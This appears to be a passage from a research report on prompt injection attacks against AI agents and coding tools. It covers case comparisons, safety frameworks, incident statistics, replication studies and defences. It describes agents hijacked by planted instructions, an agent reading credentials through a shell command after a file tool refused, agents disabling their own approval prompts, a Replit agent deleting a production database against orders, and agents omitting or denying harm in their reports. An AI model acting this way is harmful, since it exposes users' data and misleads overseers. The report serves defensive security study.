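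The security firm GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in these repositories. Wiz, another security firm, counted 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories affected over the whole campaign, including private repositories that the attackers later made public using the stolen tokens.

Neither total measures the harm done by the agents, because the script collected many of the secrets itself. The agents also didn't always follow the instructions. Wiz compared the prompts across versions of the packages and found that the attackers kept changing the wording. In one change they mentioned penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, probably to make the search seem legitimate. The tools then refused more often, because the phrase made the purpose of the search easier to recognise.

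### Permission that somebody had already given

The author of a GitHub issue has no right to direct the maintainer's agent, so a model that always treated issues as information rather than instructions would stop those attacks without losing anything the user wanted. The same rule applied to AGENTS.md files would also disable the legitimate ones, which are useful only because agents obey them. Even a perfect method of separating data from instructions would not have stopped the Nx prompt, because the script submitted it where a user types a request.

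In these cases, the attacker relied on permission that somebody had given earlier, usually for a good reason:

| Case | How the text got its authority | Who could have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder | The user had worked in the folder, so Codex trusted it | The user, before starting the agent |
| 0DIN's repository | The user asked the agent to set up the project | The user or the agent, before running the steps |
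| Amazon Q | The user installed an official extension | Amazon, before the release |
| Nx | The user or a build server installed a package | The Nx maintainers, by protecting the publishing token |

Users can do something about the first two. Forever advises them not to start agents in Downloads and to read any instruction file they didn't write, including those in a repository they have just copied. This is sensible, but people are likely to skim a file as long and dull as the one Forever found. Users had even less chance of catching the Amazon Q and Nx prompts, which arrived through the usual update channels of software they had reason to trust.

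Limiting an agent's permissions also protects against some of these attacks better than others. Codex could not have installed function-color if it had been unable to change its own settings or run commands. In the Nx attack, however, the malware was already running with the victim's rights when it started the agent, and it controlled the agent's settings. Even if every agent had refused, the malware would still have had the tokens it collected without using an agent.

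## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No single safeguard would have stopped all of these attacks, because they succeeded for different reasons. The table compares the 15 main cases. It leaves out MCPoison, in which Cursor ran a command without a model following any instruction.

| Case | Who could write the text | How the agent came to read it | Whose access it used | Outlet or action | What a person had to do | Evidence | Fix |
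|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Anyone with an account in the workspace | Search for an answer | The user's | Link in the answer | Ask a question and click | Demonstrated | Patch, August 2024 |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Anyone who could send an e-mail | Search for an answer | The user's | Image request, through Teams | Ask a question | Demonstrated | Patch, May 2025 |
| GitHub connector | Anyone with a GitHub account | Request to look at open issues | The repository owner's | Public pull request | Ask, and allow the tool calls | Demonstrated | No patch, only advice to narrow access |
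| Azure DevOps connector | A contributor to one project | Request for a code review | The reviewer's | Comment on the pull request | Ask for a review | Demonstrated | None by 21 July 2026 |
| ServiceNow | Any user who could file a ticket | Request to process the ticket | The administrator's | Copied ticket text, or a new administrator role | Ask for processing | Demonstrated | New documentation |
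| CurXecute (Cursor) | Anyone who could post in a public Slack channel | Request for a summary | The developer's | Command on the developer's computer | Ask for a summary | Demonstrated | Version 1.3.9 |
| GitHub Copilot setting | Anyone who could add text to the project | Request for help with a file | The developer's | Loss of approval prompts, then commands | Ask for help | Demonstrated | Update, August 2025 |
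| Cline | Anyone with a GitHub account | New issue started the agent | The workflow's | Package installation, then a poisoned cache | Nothing | Harm to real victims (the agent's part is inferred) | Removal of the agent, February 2026 |
| Claude Code Security Review | Anyone who could open a pull request | Pull request started the agent | The workflow's | Public comment | Nothing | Demonstrated | Block on one command |
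| Sentry | Anyone who copied a website's DSN | Request to fix open errors | The developer's | Package installation | Ask for a fix | Demonstrated (some owners' consent is unclear) | Content filter |
| Alibaba Cloud | The provider | Reply to a command | The developer's | Details of the user, computer and task | Use the command-line tool | Attempted | Promise to stop, December 2026 |
| jqwik | The library's maintainer | Test output | The developer's | Deletion of tests and code | Run the tests | Attempted | Milder text in version 1.10.1 |
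| Codex in Downloads | Unknown, perhaps any website | Instruction file in the folder | The user's | Package installation | Start an agent in the folder | Attempted | None, only advice to avoid the folder |
| Amazon Q | An outsider with a token from the build system | Prompt in an official release | The user's | Deletion of files and cloud resources | Install the extension | Attempted | Version 1.85.0 |
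| Nx | An outsider with a stolen publishing token | Prompt from an installation script | The victim's | Search for secrets, which the script then published | Install a package | Harm to real victims | Removal of the tampered versions |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the agent was a confused deputy, because it used access that whoever wrote the injected text did not have. In the other three cases (jqwik, Amazon Q and Nx), the writer had already put their own code into software on the developer's computer, and that code could have deleted or stolen files without an agent.

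Only Cline's agent and Anthropic's reviewer could be hijacked without anyone on the victim's side doing anything. In the other cases someone had to act, usually by doing something routine such as asking for a summary or running tests. Both attacks with real victims reached them through tampered npm packages, and it is unclear in both cases how much of the harm came from an agent following injected text.

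### Six recurring causes

In most of the cases, the model could not reliably identify who had written a passage. Slack AI received a developer's private note and an attacker's message in one prompt, and Cline's agent received a title written by a stranger inside its own instructions. But correctly labeling each passage's author would not have helped in the Alibaba Cloud and jqwik cases, where the text came from a genuine sender, or in the Nx case, where the malware submitted its prompt as the user.

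In the GitHub, Azure DevOps and ServiceNow cases, the clearest cause is that the agents had more authority than their tasks required. Cline's agent had shell access that it did not need for sorting issues. Some credentials that no agent held were also too broad. Amazon's build system had a token with too many rights, and Cline's nightly credentials could publish ordinary releases. Slack AI is the main counterexample, because the assistant had to read the developer's private channel to find the key she had asked for.

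Slack AI, EchoLeak, the GitHub connector and the Azure DevOps connector all leaked data after private material and an outsider's text had entered the same session. Keeping the two apart would have stopped those leaks, but not the attacks involving jqwik and Amazon Q, where the injected instructions were to delete things. Cline used separate jobs, but this did not protect its publishing credentials because the jobs shared a cache.

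Vendors remove open outlets more often than any other cause. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists 14 earlier products with leaks of this kind, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all such leaks, usually by closing the outlet. Restricting an agent to approved domains can still leave an outlet open. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which had this restriction. Anthropic's own domain was approved, so PromptArmor had the agent upload the user's files there, into an account the attacker controlled. Closing outlets also doesn't prevent deletion or a change of role.

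In the CurXecute and Copilot attacks, the agent could change the settings that limited it. Maloyan and Namiot write that nobody had treated Copilot's automatic-approval setting as security-sensitive before the disclosure, and that Microsoft's fix required the user to turn it on explicitly. A changed setting can also outlast the session. In Forever's tests, Codex added a connector whose command would run again in every later project.

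An approval prompt can also fail when nobody has changed the settings. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2025-65099) that let a project's configuration file run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. Bypassed approval was not a cause in the Slack AI or EchoLeak cases, which had no approval step. Manifold's testers had turned the prompts off themselves before they attacked the Azure DevOps connector.

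In the Cline and Anthropic reviewer cases, strangers could set off the agent through automatic triggers, so an attacker could choose when to attack and try again without waiting for anyone. Removing these triggers would still leave the 13 cases in which a person started the agent or installed the software. A person's involvement often gave little protection. The Azure DevOps reviewer and the EchoLeak victim, for example, had no reason to suspect that the agent would read anything unusual.

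### The lethal trifecta

None of the six causes occurs in every case, and most attacks needed several at once. Two short tests therefore check for dangerous combinations. The lethal trifecta, which Willison described in June 2025, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can access private data, read outside text, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents that theft. Willison considers the last generally the easiest to remove, because an agent without private data or outside text is much less useful.

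The test fits the Slack AI, EchoLeak and GitHub cases well. The Azure DevOps attack fits only if "external" includes a page inside the company's own system. A company that counted only connections to the internet would have missed this outlet.

jqwik doesn't fit at all. An agent with no network connection and no private data could still have followed the instruction to delete tests, because it needed only the test output and permission to change files. The prompt in Amazon Q was also destructive, and ServiceNow's agents could make an attacker an administrator without sending any data out. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged this gap, writing that his test covers only the theft of data and that injected instructions can do even nastier things.

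A typical coding agent has all three parts, so the test would still flag it. But if a developer responds by cutting off its network access, which stops it from leaking data, the agent can still delete data.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include destructive actions. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

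- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering a system in any way, such as deleting a file or editing a record. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Spam could instruct it to forward private e-mails to an attacker. The developer can remove its exposure to untrusted input (A) by letting it read only e-mails from trusted senders, or its access to private data (B) by running it in a test environment without real data. To remove its ability to communicate freely (C), the developer can restrict its replies to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. Which of the three an agent has may also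 change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Here is how the two tests apply to what each attack used:

| Cases | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, EchoLeak, GitHub connector, Claude Code Security Review | All three parts | A, B and C |
| Azure DevOps, ServiceNow (copied ticket) | All three, if "external" includes the company's own system | A, B and C |
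| ServiceNow (administrator role) | No outlet needed | A, B and C |
| CurXecute, Copilot setting, Sentry, Codex in Downloads | No outlet needed to run code, though theft could follow | A, B and C |
| Cline | No outlet needed to poison the cache | A, B and C, though the workflow file did not list access to the cache |
| Alibaba Cloud | All three, if the user distrusts the provider's replies | A, B and C, on the same condition |
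| jqwik | No private data or outlet needed | A, B and C, if the user distrusts test output |
| Amazon Q | No untrusted content, private data or outlet needed | B and C |
| Nx | Private data only | B only |

The Rule of Two covers the destructive attacks that the trifecta does not, except the Amazon Q attack. The Amazon Q and Nx prompts reached the agents as if the user had written them, so even an agent that read only its user's requests would have been exposed. In the Nx attack, the agent did not need a way to send data out, because the malware did that itself.

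Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", since an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can act only where damage is unimportant, as in a sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed "safe" to "lower risk".

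Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent but less useful for telling coding agents apart. Source code counts as sensitive and editing it counts as changing state, so nearly every coding agent has properties B and C. The developer must then either keep out untrusted text or supervise the agent. For an agent that works on a company's internal code, Meta suggests filtering text by author. Such a filter would have to cover error reports and the test output of every library, as well as files and tickets.

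Human supervision can also fail. Cursor asked the user about a new connector only after the connector had started running, and Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts. Meta warns that users may confirm warnings blindly. It also says its rule should supplement, not replace, least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its job requires.

The result also depends on what the tester counts as one agent. In ServiceNow, one agent read tickets and another changed records. An administrator who tested them separately could have found A and B in one and B and C in the other, and passed both, even though together they had all three. Cline's sorting job and its nightly release job also seemed separate until the attacker used the cache to get from one to the other.

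### The dispute over the root cause

Both tests are based on the assumption that the model may follow an outsider's instructions. Sources disagree about whether this is the root cause. David C thinks it is, and Liu and colleagues call the root cause "architectural, not behavioral", because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. On this view, training and filters can make attacks rarer but cannot eliminate them.

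Others see a familiar failure of access control, where someone gave a program too many rights or left out a check. In the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, a commenter argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should assume the model can do everything the credential allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there.

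The Slack AI case is the best evidence for blaming the model, because an assistant with narrower permissions could not have answered the developer's question. heise online reported that the GitHub attack also worked without a bug in the connector. Microsoft's repeated repairs to Copilot fit this view too, because each one blocked a particular route while the model kept following instructions in text from outsiders.

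An agent's permissions are more useful than its model for predicting how far an attack will get. Differences in permissions help explain why the damage varied so much, which the model's weakness doesn't. Without a shell, Cline's agent could have done little worse than apply a wrong label, and a token limited to a single project would have stopped the Azure DevOps leak.

Some hijackings don't require the model to make a mistake. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents four attacks from July 2026 as examples of one flaw. In one, found by Manifold, any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension started a built-in task when it registered a click, without checking that the click came from the user. Grouping this attack with injected instructions obscures the fact that programmers can fix it completely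 by adding an ordinary check.

Access control has trouble preventing harm that an agent can do with permissions it reasonably needs. A coding agent has to be able to edit tests, and the same permission lets it follow the instruction in jqwik's text to delete them. In the GitInject experiments, an instruction file led a reviewer to approve insecure code, which it could do because a reviewer needs permission to give opinions.

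Liu and colleagues argue that restricting an agent's permissions is not enough. Part of their evidence is that Cursor, before version 2.3, ran certain commands built into the shell even when the user's list of permitted commands was empty (CVE-2026-22708). This is weak support because Cursor enforced the limit badly, so the flaw doesn't show that a sound limit would fail. Their AIShellJack tests are better evidence, because agents in those tests wrote harmful commands into source code that the developer might run later.

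Both causes contributed to an attack on Antigravity, Google's code editor. Willison describes PromptArmor's November 2025 demonstration, in which instructions in tiny print on a web page told the agent to collect cloud credentials. Antigravity's file-reading tool refused to open the file that held them, so the agent read it with a shell command. Google's restriction didn't block that command, which is a failure of access control, and the agent worked around the restriction because it was following the web page's instructions.

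Ravia also finds that EchoLeak combined an injected instruction with conventional web flaws. He compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. The sender of an outside e-mail had no right to internal data but could get it through the model.

The model's inability to separate data from instructions explains why an outsider can start most of these attacks, and the agent's access explains most of the difference in damage. David C accepts the first explanation but also addresses access, passing on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. Neither explanation covers the Nx attack, because the malware already had the victim's rights and prompted the agent as its user.

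### Expected behaviour, or a flaw that needs an advisory

The disagreement about causes also appears in how vendors answer reports. Slack and ServiceNow called the behaviour intended, GitHub described a leak from Copilot as an architectural limitation, and Microsoft called the Azure DevOps attack a known class of AI risk. Google's position on Antigravity was less consistent. Willison quotes a researcher who reported a leak through images and said Google had classed it as intended behaviour. Yet Google's page for people who report flaws listed data theft and code execution through injected instructions as known issues that it was working to fix and would not pay bounties for.

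Vendors have a good argument when customers create the dangerous combination themselves. Willison agrees that vendors cannot protect users who mix tools from different sources. In the GitHub case, the owner chose the broad token. OpenAI expects a company's security team to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. The team can limit the tasks with narrow permissions, but verifying on whose behalf the agent acts is much harder when a stranger's text may have caused the action.

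The argument is weaker when the vendor chose the settings. ServiceNow turned on all three settings that let its agents recruit one another. Antigravity's default list of approved websites included one where anybody can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. The flaw in Claude for Chrome existed whatever the user chose, though the user's choice could make it more serious. Manifold rated it high by default and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, according to Constantin.

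A vendor can sometimes change behaviour that it has called "intended". Slack deployed a patch one day after using the word, so it could evidently fix at least part of what it had defended.

Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a chatbot into saying something it should refuse to say. Willison finds that developers who confuse the two often ignore reports of injected instructions, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. But injected instructions put the developers' own users at risk, because the agent can access their data.

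Researchers such as Guan want public advisories and CVE numbers so that customers learn about a danger. *Exfil through an approved tool*, a security program's documentation, reports finding neither a CVE number nor a vendor response for the GitHub connector. In August 2025, somebody filed a report reproducing the attack, but it went stale without an official reply. GitHub may have answered elsewhere, but a customer looking for guidance would have found little.

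One can reasonably object to giving every such attack a CVE number, because the catalogue works best when each number identifies particular versions of a product and users can look up which update to install. If it covered every agent that might follow instructions in a stranger's text, it would list most agents on the market, and their users would have no update to install. That objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's review tool, because Anthropic had changed the tool and some projects were still pinned to the old version.

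An advisory is also useful without an update if customers can protect themselves by changing a setting. By that standard, ServiceNow should have told customers directly about its defaults instead of relying on new documentation, and GitHub should have warned users about broad tokens. There was less reason to issue an advisory for EchoLeak, since customers had nothing to install, yet it received a CVE number.

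## How often such attacks cause harm, and whether current models still follow them

Researchers have demonstrated injection attacks on dozens of shipped products, but there are few reports of harm to real victims. The rate of harm can't be calculated from those reports because nobody knows how many agents read untrusted content each day. The evidence comes from lists of publicly known incidents and from experiments that measure how often particular models follow particular injected instructions.

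ROGUE-AI, a November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University, attributes 82 of its 199 incidents to "untrusted instructions", its term for injected instructions. Such instructions account for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild.

In 62 of those 72 incidents there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database, although the user had told it to change nothing without permission. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents.

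The paper doesn't identify the two injections. One may be a theft it mentions, in which a Morse code message led the chatbot Grok to relay an order that moved funds out of a crypto wallet. But the paper doesn't give that incident's label, so the team could have classed it as manipulation instead.

The labels lower the count somewhat because each incident gets only one root cause, and "untrusted component" covers any tool, package, skill or rule file that was malicious or changed after approval. A malicious AGENTS.md file would therefore count as a component, even though the agent follows it as an instruction. The Nx attack could also get that label, because its victims installed a tampered package.

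But the gap is too large to come from labelling errors alone, even though the exact numbers are uncertain. Only 10 of the 72 harmful incidents involved any attacker. Even if all 10 were injections, they would make up 14% of the harmful incidents, compared with 85% of the demonstrations. A model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, and its labels for whether an attacker was involved matched the originals in 66 cases.

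### Attempts on the open web

Attackers are attempting prompt injection on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Many planted instructions are harmless. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes scans by Google and the security firm Forcepoint, which found pranks and advice to AI tools as well as attempts to steal data or delete files. One text contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The scans did not measure how often agents obeyed the instructions.

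Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, links injected instructions to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. That count reflects the range of attacks that can use the technique and doesn't measure how many victims it has had. The article's opening example is a tampered software package that people downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours.

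OWASP's roundup for the third quarter of 2026 highlights three incidents, none of which SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* attributes to an injected instruction. In two of them, agents left their test environments. The third was self-spreading malware, although it exploited the configuration files of coding assistants.

### Rebuilding the incidents with and without the blamed cause

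A report of an incident usually names a cause but can't show that removing it would have prevented the harm. Wang and colleagues tested this by experiment. AI agents checked each report against the most detailed source available, then rebuilt the incident offline with invented data. They also built a matched control, which was the same except that it lacked the blamed cause. For an injected instruction, the control had neutral text of equal length in the same place. The effect of the cause is then

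effect = harm rate with the cause − harm rate without it

The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each one three times with each of five current models. It used ordinary code to check files, sent mail and network logs for harm, because agents often misreport what they have done. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that included the cause blamed for the incident, and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

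Twelve of the replications rebuilt published injection attacks on shipped products, including EchoLeak and the attack on GitHub's connector. The five models caused harm in 2 of the 180 sessions that tested these attacks. The rate was low partly because the agent didn't always read the attacker's text, which reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. Even if both harmful sessions were among those 108, the harm rate in them would be about 2%.

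A more serious problem is that some replications lacked details of the original product. Several of the real attacks worked because the chat window loaded an image automatically, a detail the public reports sometimes omitted. The researchers later reran eight of the twelve attacks after restoring such details or allowing the agent more steps. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, caused harm at least once in five of the eight. Each current model did so in zero to four.

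Current models therefore resist these attacks better than GPT-4.1-mini does, but the figure of 2 in 180 understates their risk. EchoLeak and the GitHub attack never succeeded in these tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused both, calling the requests attacks. However, when a single replication causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%.

The results differ when the attacker supplies a component instead of a message. The table shows how often each model caused harm in the main runs. The first column includes the twelve published attacks.

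| Model | Injected instructions (43 replications) | Untrusted components (13) | No attacker (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected instructions, but it caused harm in most sessions with a malicious component. The harm rates for malicious components partly reflect how the components work, since some do harm as soon as an agent calls them. With others, the harm depends on what the agent chooses to do. For example, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions.

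The replications are simulations, and building them involved guesswork. When another model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, only 6 of its versions matched the first versions on whether the incident would repeat. The broad differences between causes are more reliable than the result for any one incident.

### Why tests of instruction files give higher rates

The component rates are close to those from earlier tests of instruction files. AIShellJack succeeded in 41% to 84% of its tests on Cursor and Copilot, and Forever's file worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts. These results are consistent with the 2 in 180, because agents are meant to follow instruction files but not orders in a stranger's e-mail.

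The studies also count success differently. AIShellJack included partly executed commands, whereas ROGUE-AI required evidence of actual harm in its simulated environment.

In newer tests, attack success also varied by product. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) found that ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code. Attacks through AGENTS.md succeeded against Codex in 63.3% of cases, while those through CLAUDE.md succeeded against Claude Code in only 13.3%. Claude Code was more resistant, but it also completed far fewer of its legitimate tasks.

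*Beyond the Payload* (2026), which planted instructions in code repositories, likewise found Codex the most vulnerable and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 the most resistant. Attacks succeeded most often, and agents warned the user least often, when the user had only asked the agent to run the tests.

Instruction files may also be better at making an agent run a command than at making it write insecure code. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenCode with files meant to make them produce insecure code. Over 36 tasks, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. The study is small, but it is a reason not to apply AIShellJack's rates to every kind of harm.

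*INFUSE* (2026) reports that 19.6% of its attack runs succeeded, but this is an average across models that include old ones such as GPT-4o mini. A company that uses a recent model can't estimate its own risk from that figure.

### Two other lists of incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a public catalogue of 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. The catalogue covers a longer period than ROGUE-AI and has wider rules for inclusion. Each record must cite and quote a source, and counts as harm only if a real party suffered the consequences. The registry therefore lists EchoLeak as a demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit in the title of their paper.

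Of the 285 records from vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, only 5 involved harm. One appears to be the Cline case, since its description mentions an exposed token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised release. In another, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

The registry and ROGUE-AI differ on how often attackers are involved, but they count different things. Among the registry's records of generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, 44 attacks in the wild caused harm, compared with 34 failures without an attacker. The corresponding figures in ROGUE-AI are 10 and 62. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents whose own operators used them maliciously, while the registry has a category for misuse. The registry's 44 attacks also include kinds other than injected instructions, so they don't show that injected instructions cause more harm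 than ROGUE-AI's figures suggest.

Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts as failure rates. One record can cover a single victim or a whole campaign, so Cline's tampered release would count once however many computers it reached. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by cheating on a test. METR selected these cases for the agent's own overreach or deception, so the list can't show how often outsiders hijack agents. It does show how much such a list depends on who publishes, since METR took 18 cases from its own evaluations and 21 from Anthropic's reports on new models.

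*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use of coding tools. This supports ROGUE-AI's finding that agents often do harm without an attacker, but GitHub issues include only failures that somebody noticed.

### What people notice and what they publish

The lists are likely to undercount injected instructions compared with accidental deletions. Developers will probably notice a missing database the same day and may write about it, but they may never find out that an agent has leaked a password.

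An agent's own account often doesn't reveal the harm it did. In the ROGUE-AI tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Attackers can also try to keep the harm out of the agent's account. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which most attacks had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks.

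Organisations that discover a breach may report it late or not at all. A security failure at METR in March allowed the theft of an API key, but METR (2026) described it only at the end of August. The failure did not involve an injected instruction, but it shows that even an organisation that studies incidents can take months to report its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding sites where AI agents had gathered without permission, which raised concerns about how much AI companies disclose.

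Demonstrations are more likely to be reported than real incidents because they bring rewards. A researcher who hijacks a well-known product can earn a bounty and a conference talk, and a security firm can use the result to sell protection. People get no comparable reward for reporting that their own agent did damage, such as deleting the wrong folder. Gray Swan's contest offered $40,000 in prizes, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later, more ambitious three-week bug bounty sponsored by several AI companies.

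The share of recorded attacks that involve harm depends partly on who publishes them, because a few prolific researchers can account for many of the records. Embrace The Red, the site where Rehberger published his attack on Copilot, supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis, and none of the 75 involved harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with harm from 24% to 31%.

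Tests based on published attacks are also biased, because vendors can train their models to refuse those attacks. Gray Swan gives AI companies data on attacks against their own models for this kind of training. In ROGUE-AI, almost all the harm from injected instructions came from replications that did not rebuild a public exploit, as one would expect if models had learned to refuse the public ones.

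Wang and colleagues checked whether models recognised the incidents. Three models, shown the opening of each replication, could name the right incident for only 12 of the 108, and those 12 caused harm about as often as the others. Simple recall therefore probably doesn't explain the results. But a model can learn to refuse a type of attack without remembering a particular example, so a new type may still work.

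### Three hundred attempts at a 1% success rate

A low success rate protects less than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

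These numbers are realistic. In Anthropic's tests, an attacker that adapted its texts had a success rate of 1.4% against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with its safeguards on. In Gray Swan's contest, participants made an average of about 585 attempts each. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants could see the agent's earlier conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

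The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. If an agent always refuses a certain text, sending it 300 times won't work. In the GitInject tests, for example, five runs of the same attack on the same model always had the same outcome.

Agents also differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose half of all agents are immune to an attacker's methods and the other half follow 2% of attempts. The average is still 1%, but 300 attempts on one randomly chosen agent have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, because none will work if the agent is immune.

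Measurements on Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect. The measured values below come from a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

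The formula's estimate is nearly right for 10 attempts but much too high for 100, probably because some of the test's scenarios were far harder to attack than others.

It can also be too low, because attackers learn from failure. The adaptive program that Fendley and colleagues used, for example, usually needed only a few attempts. But a defender can respond to the first suspicious issue by blocking an account or changing a workflow, and the remaining attempts may have no chance of succeeding.

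A single attempt is less likely to succeed against newer models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. At 0.2%, an attacker would need about 1,500 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Other current models did worse on the same test, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

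The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's own 129 browser scenarios. However, a model that resists every attack in one test can still fail in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards.

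An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims, for example by opening an issue in each of 300 projects. At an average success rate of 1%, the expected number of hijacked agents is three, whether or not the attempts are independent. If all the projects use the same model and similar workflows, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together, so the attacker may hijack none of the agents or many of them.

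## Which permission limits and content checks stop the attacks

Even newer models follow some injected instructions, so developers can add checks on what the model reads, such as labels and classifiers, or limit what the agent can do. Content checks are easy to add, but attackers have repeatedly got past them by rewording their text. Limits on actions are harder to get past, but they take more work to set up and can block legitimate tasks.

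### Labels and classifiers

Spotlighting, which Microsoft used in some of its Azure DevOps tools, marks outside text so the model can recognize it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three forms. Delimiting puts markers around the text, marking inserts a symbol throughout it, and encoding rewrites it in another notation. All three require only a change to the prompt, and in the paper's own tests they made attacks much less successful.

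Google tested a defense for its Gemini models that inserted a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of e-mails. The system prompt warned the model about text marked this way. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the defense worked mainly because the extra tokens broke up the wording of the attacks. That is less reassuring than if the model had learned to treat marked text as data. Google's researchers also expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

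Injection classifiers, like the one Aim Labs bypassed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, require no change to the agent's own model, but they block some harmless text.

### Attackers who revise their text

Researchers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the text in response to the defence. The team's programs wrote a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next text. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

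For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table gives results for eight of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Labels text by its source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
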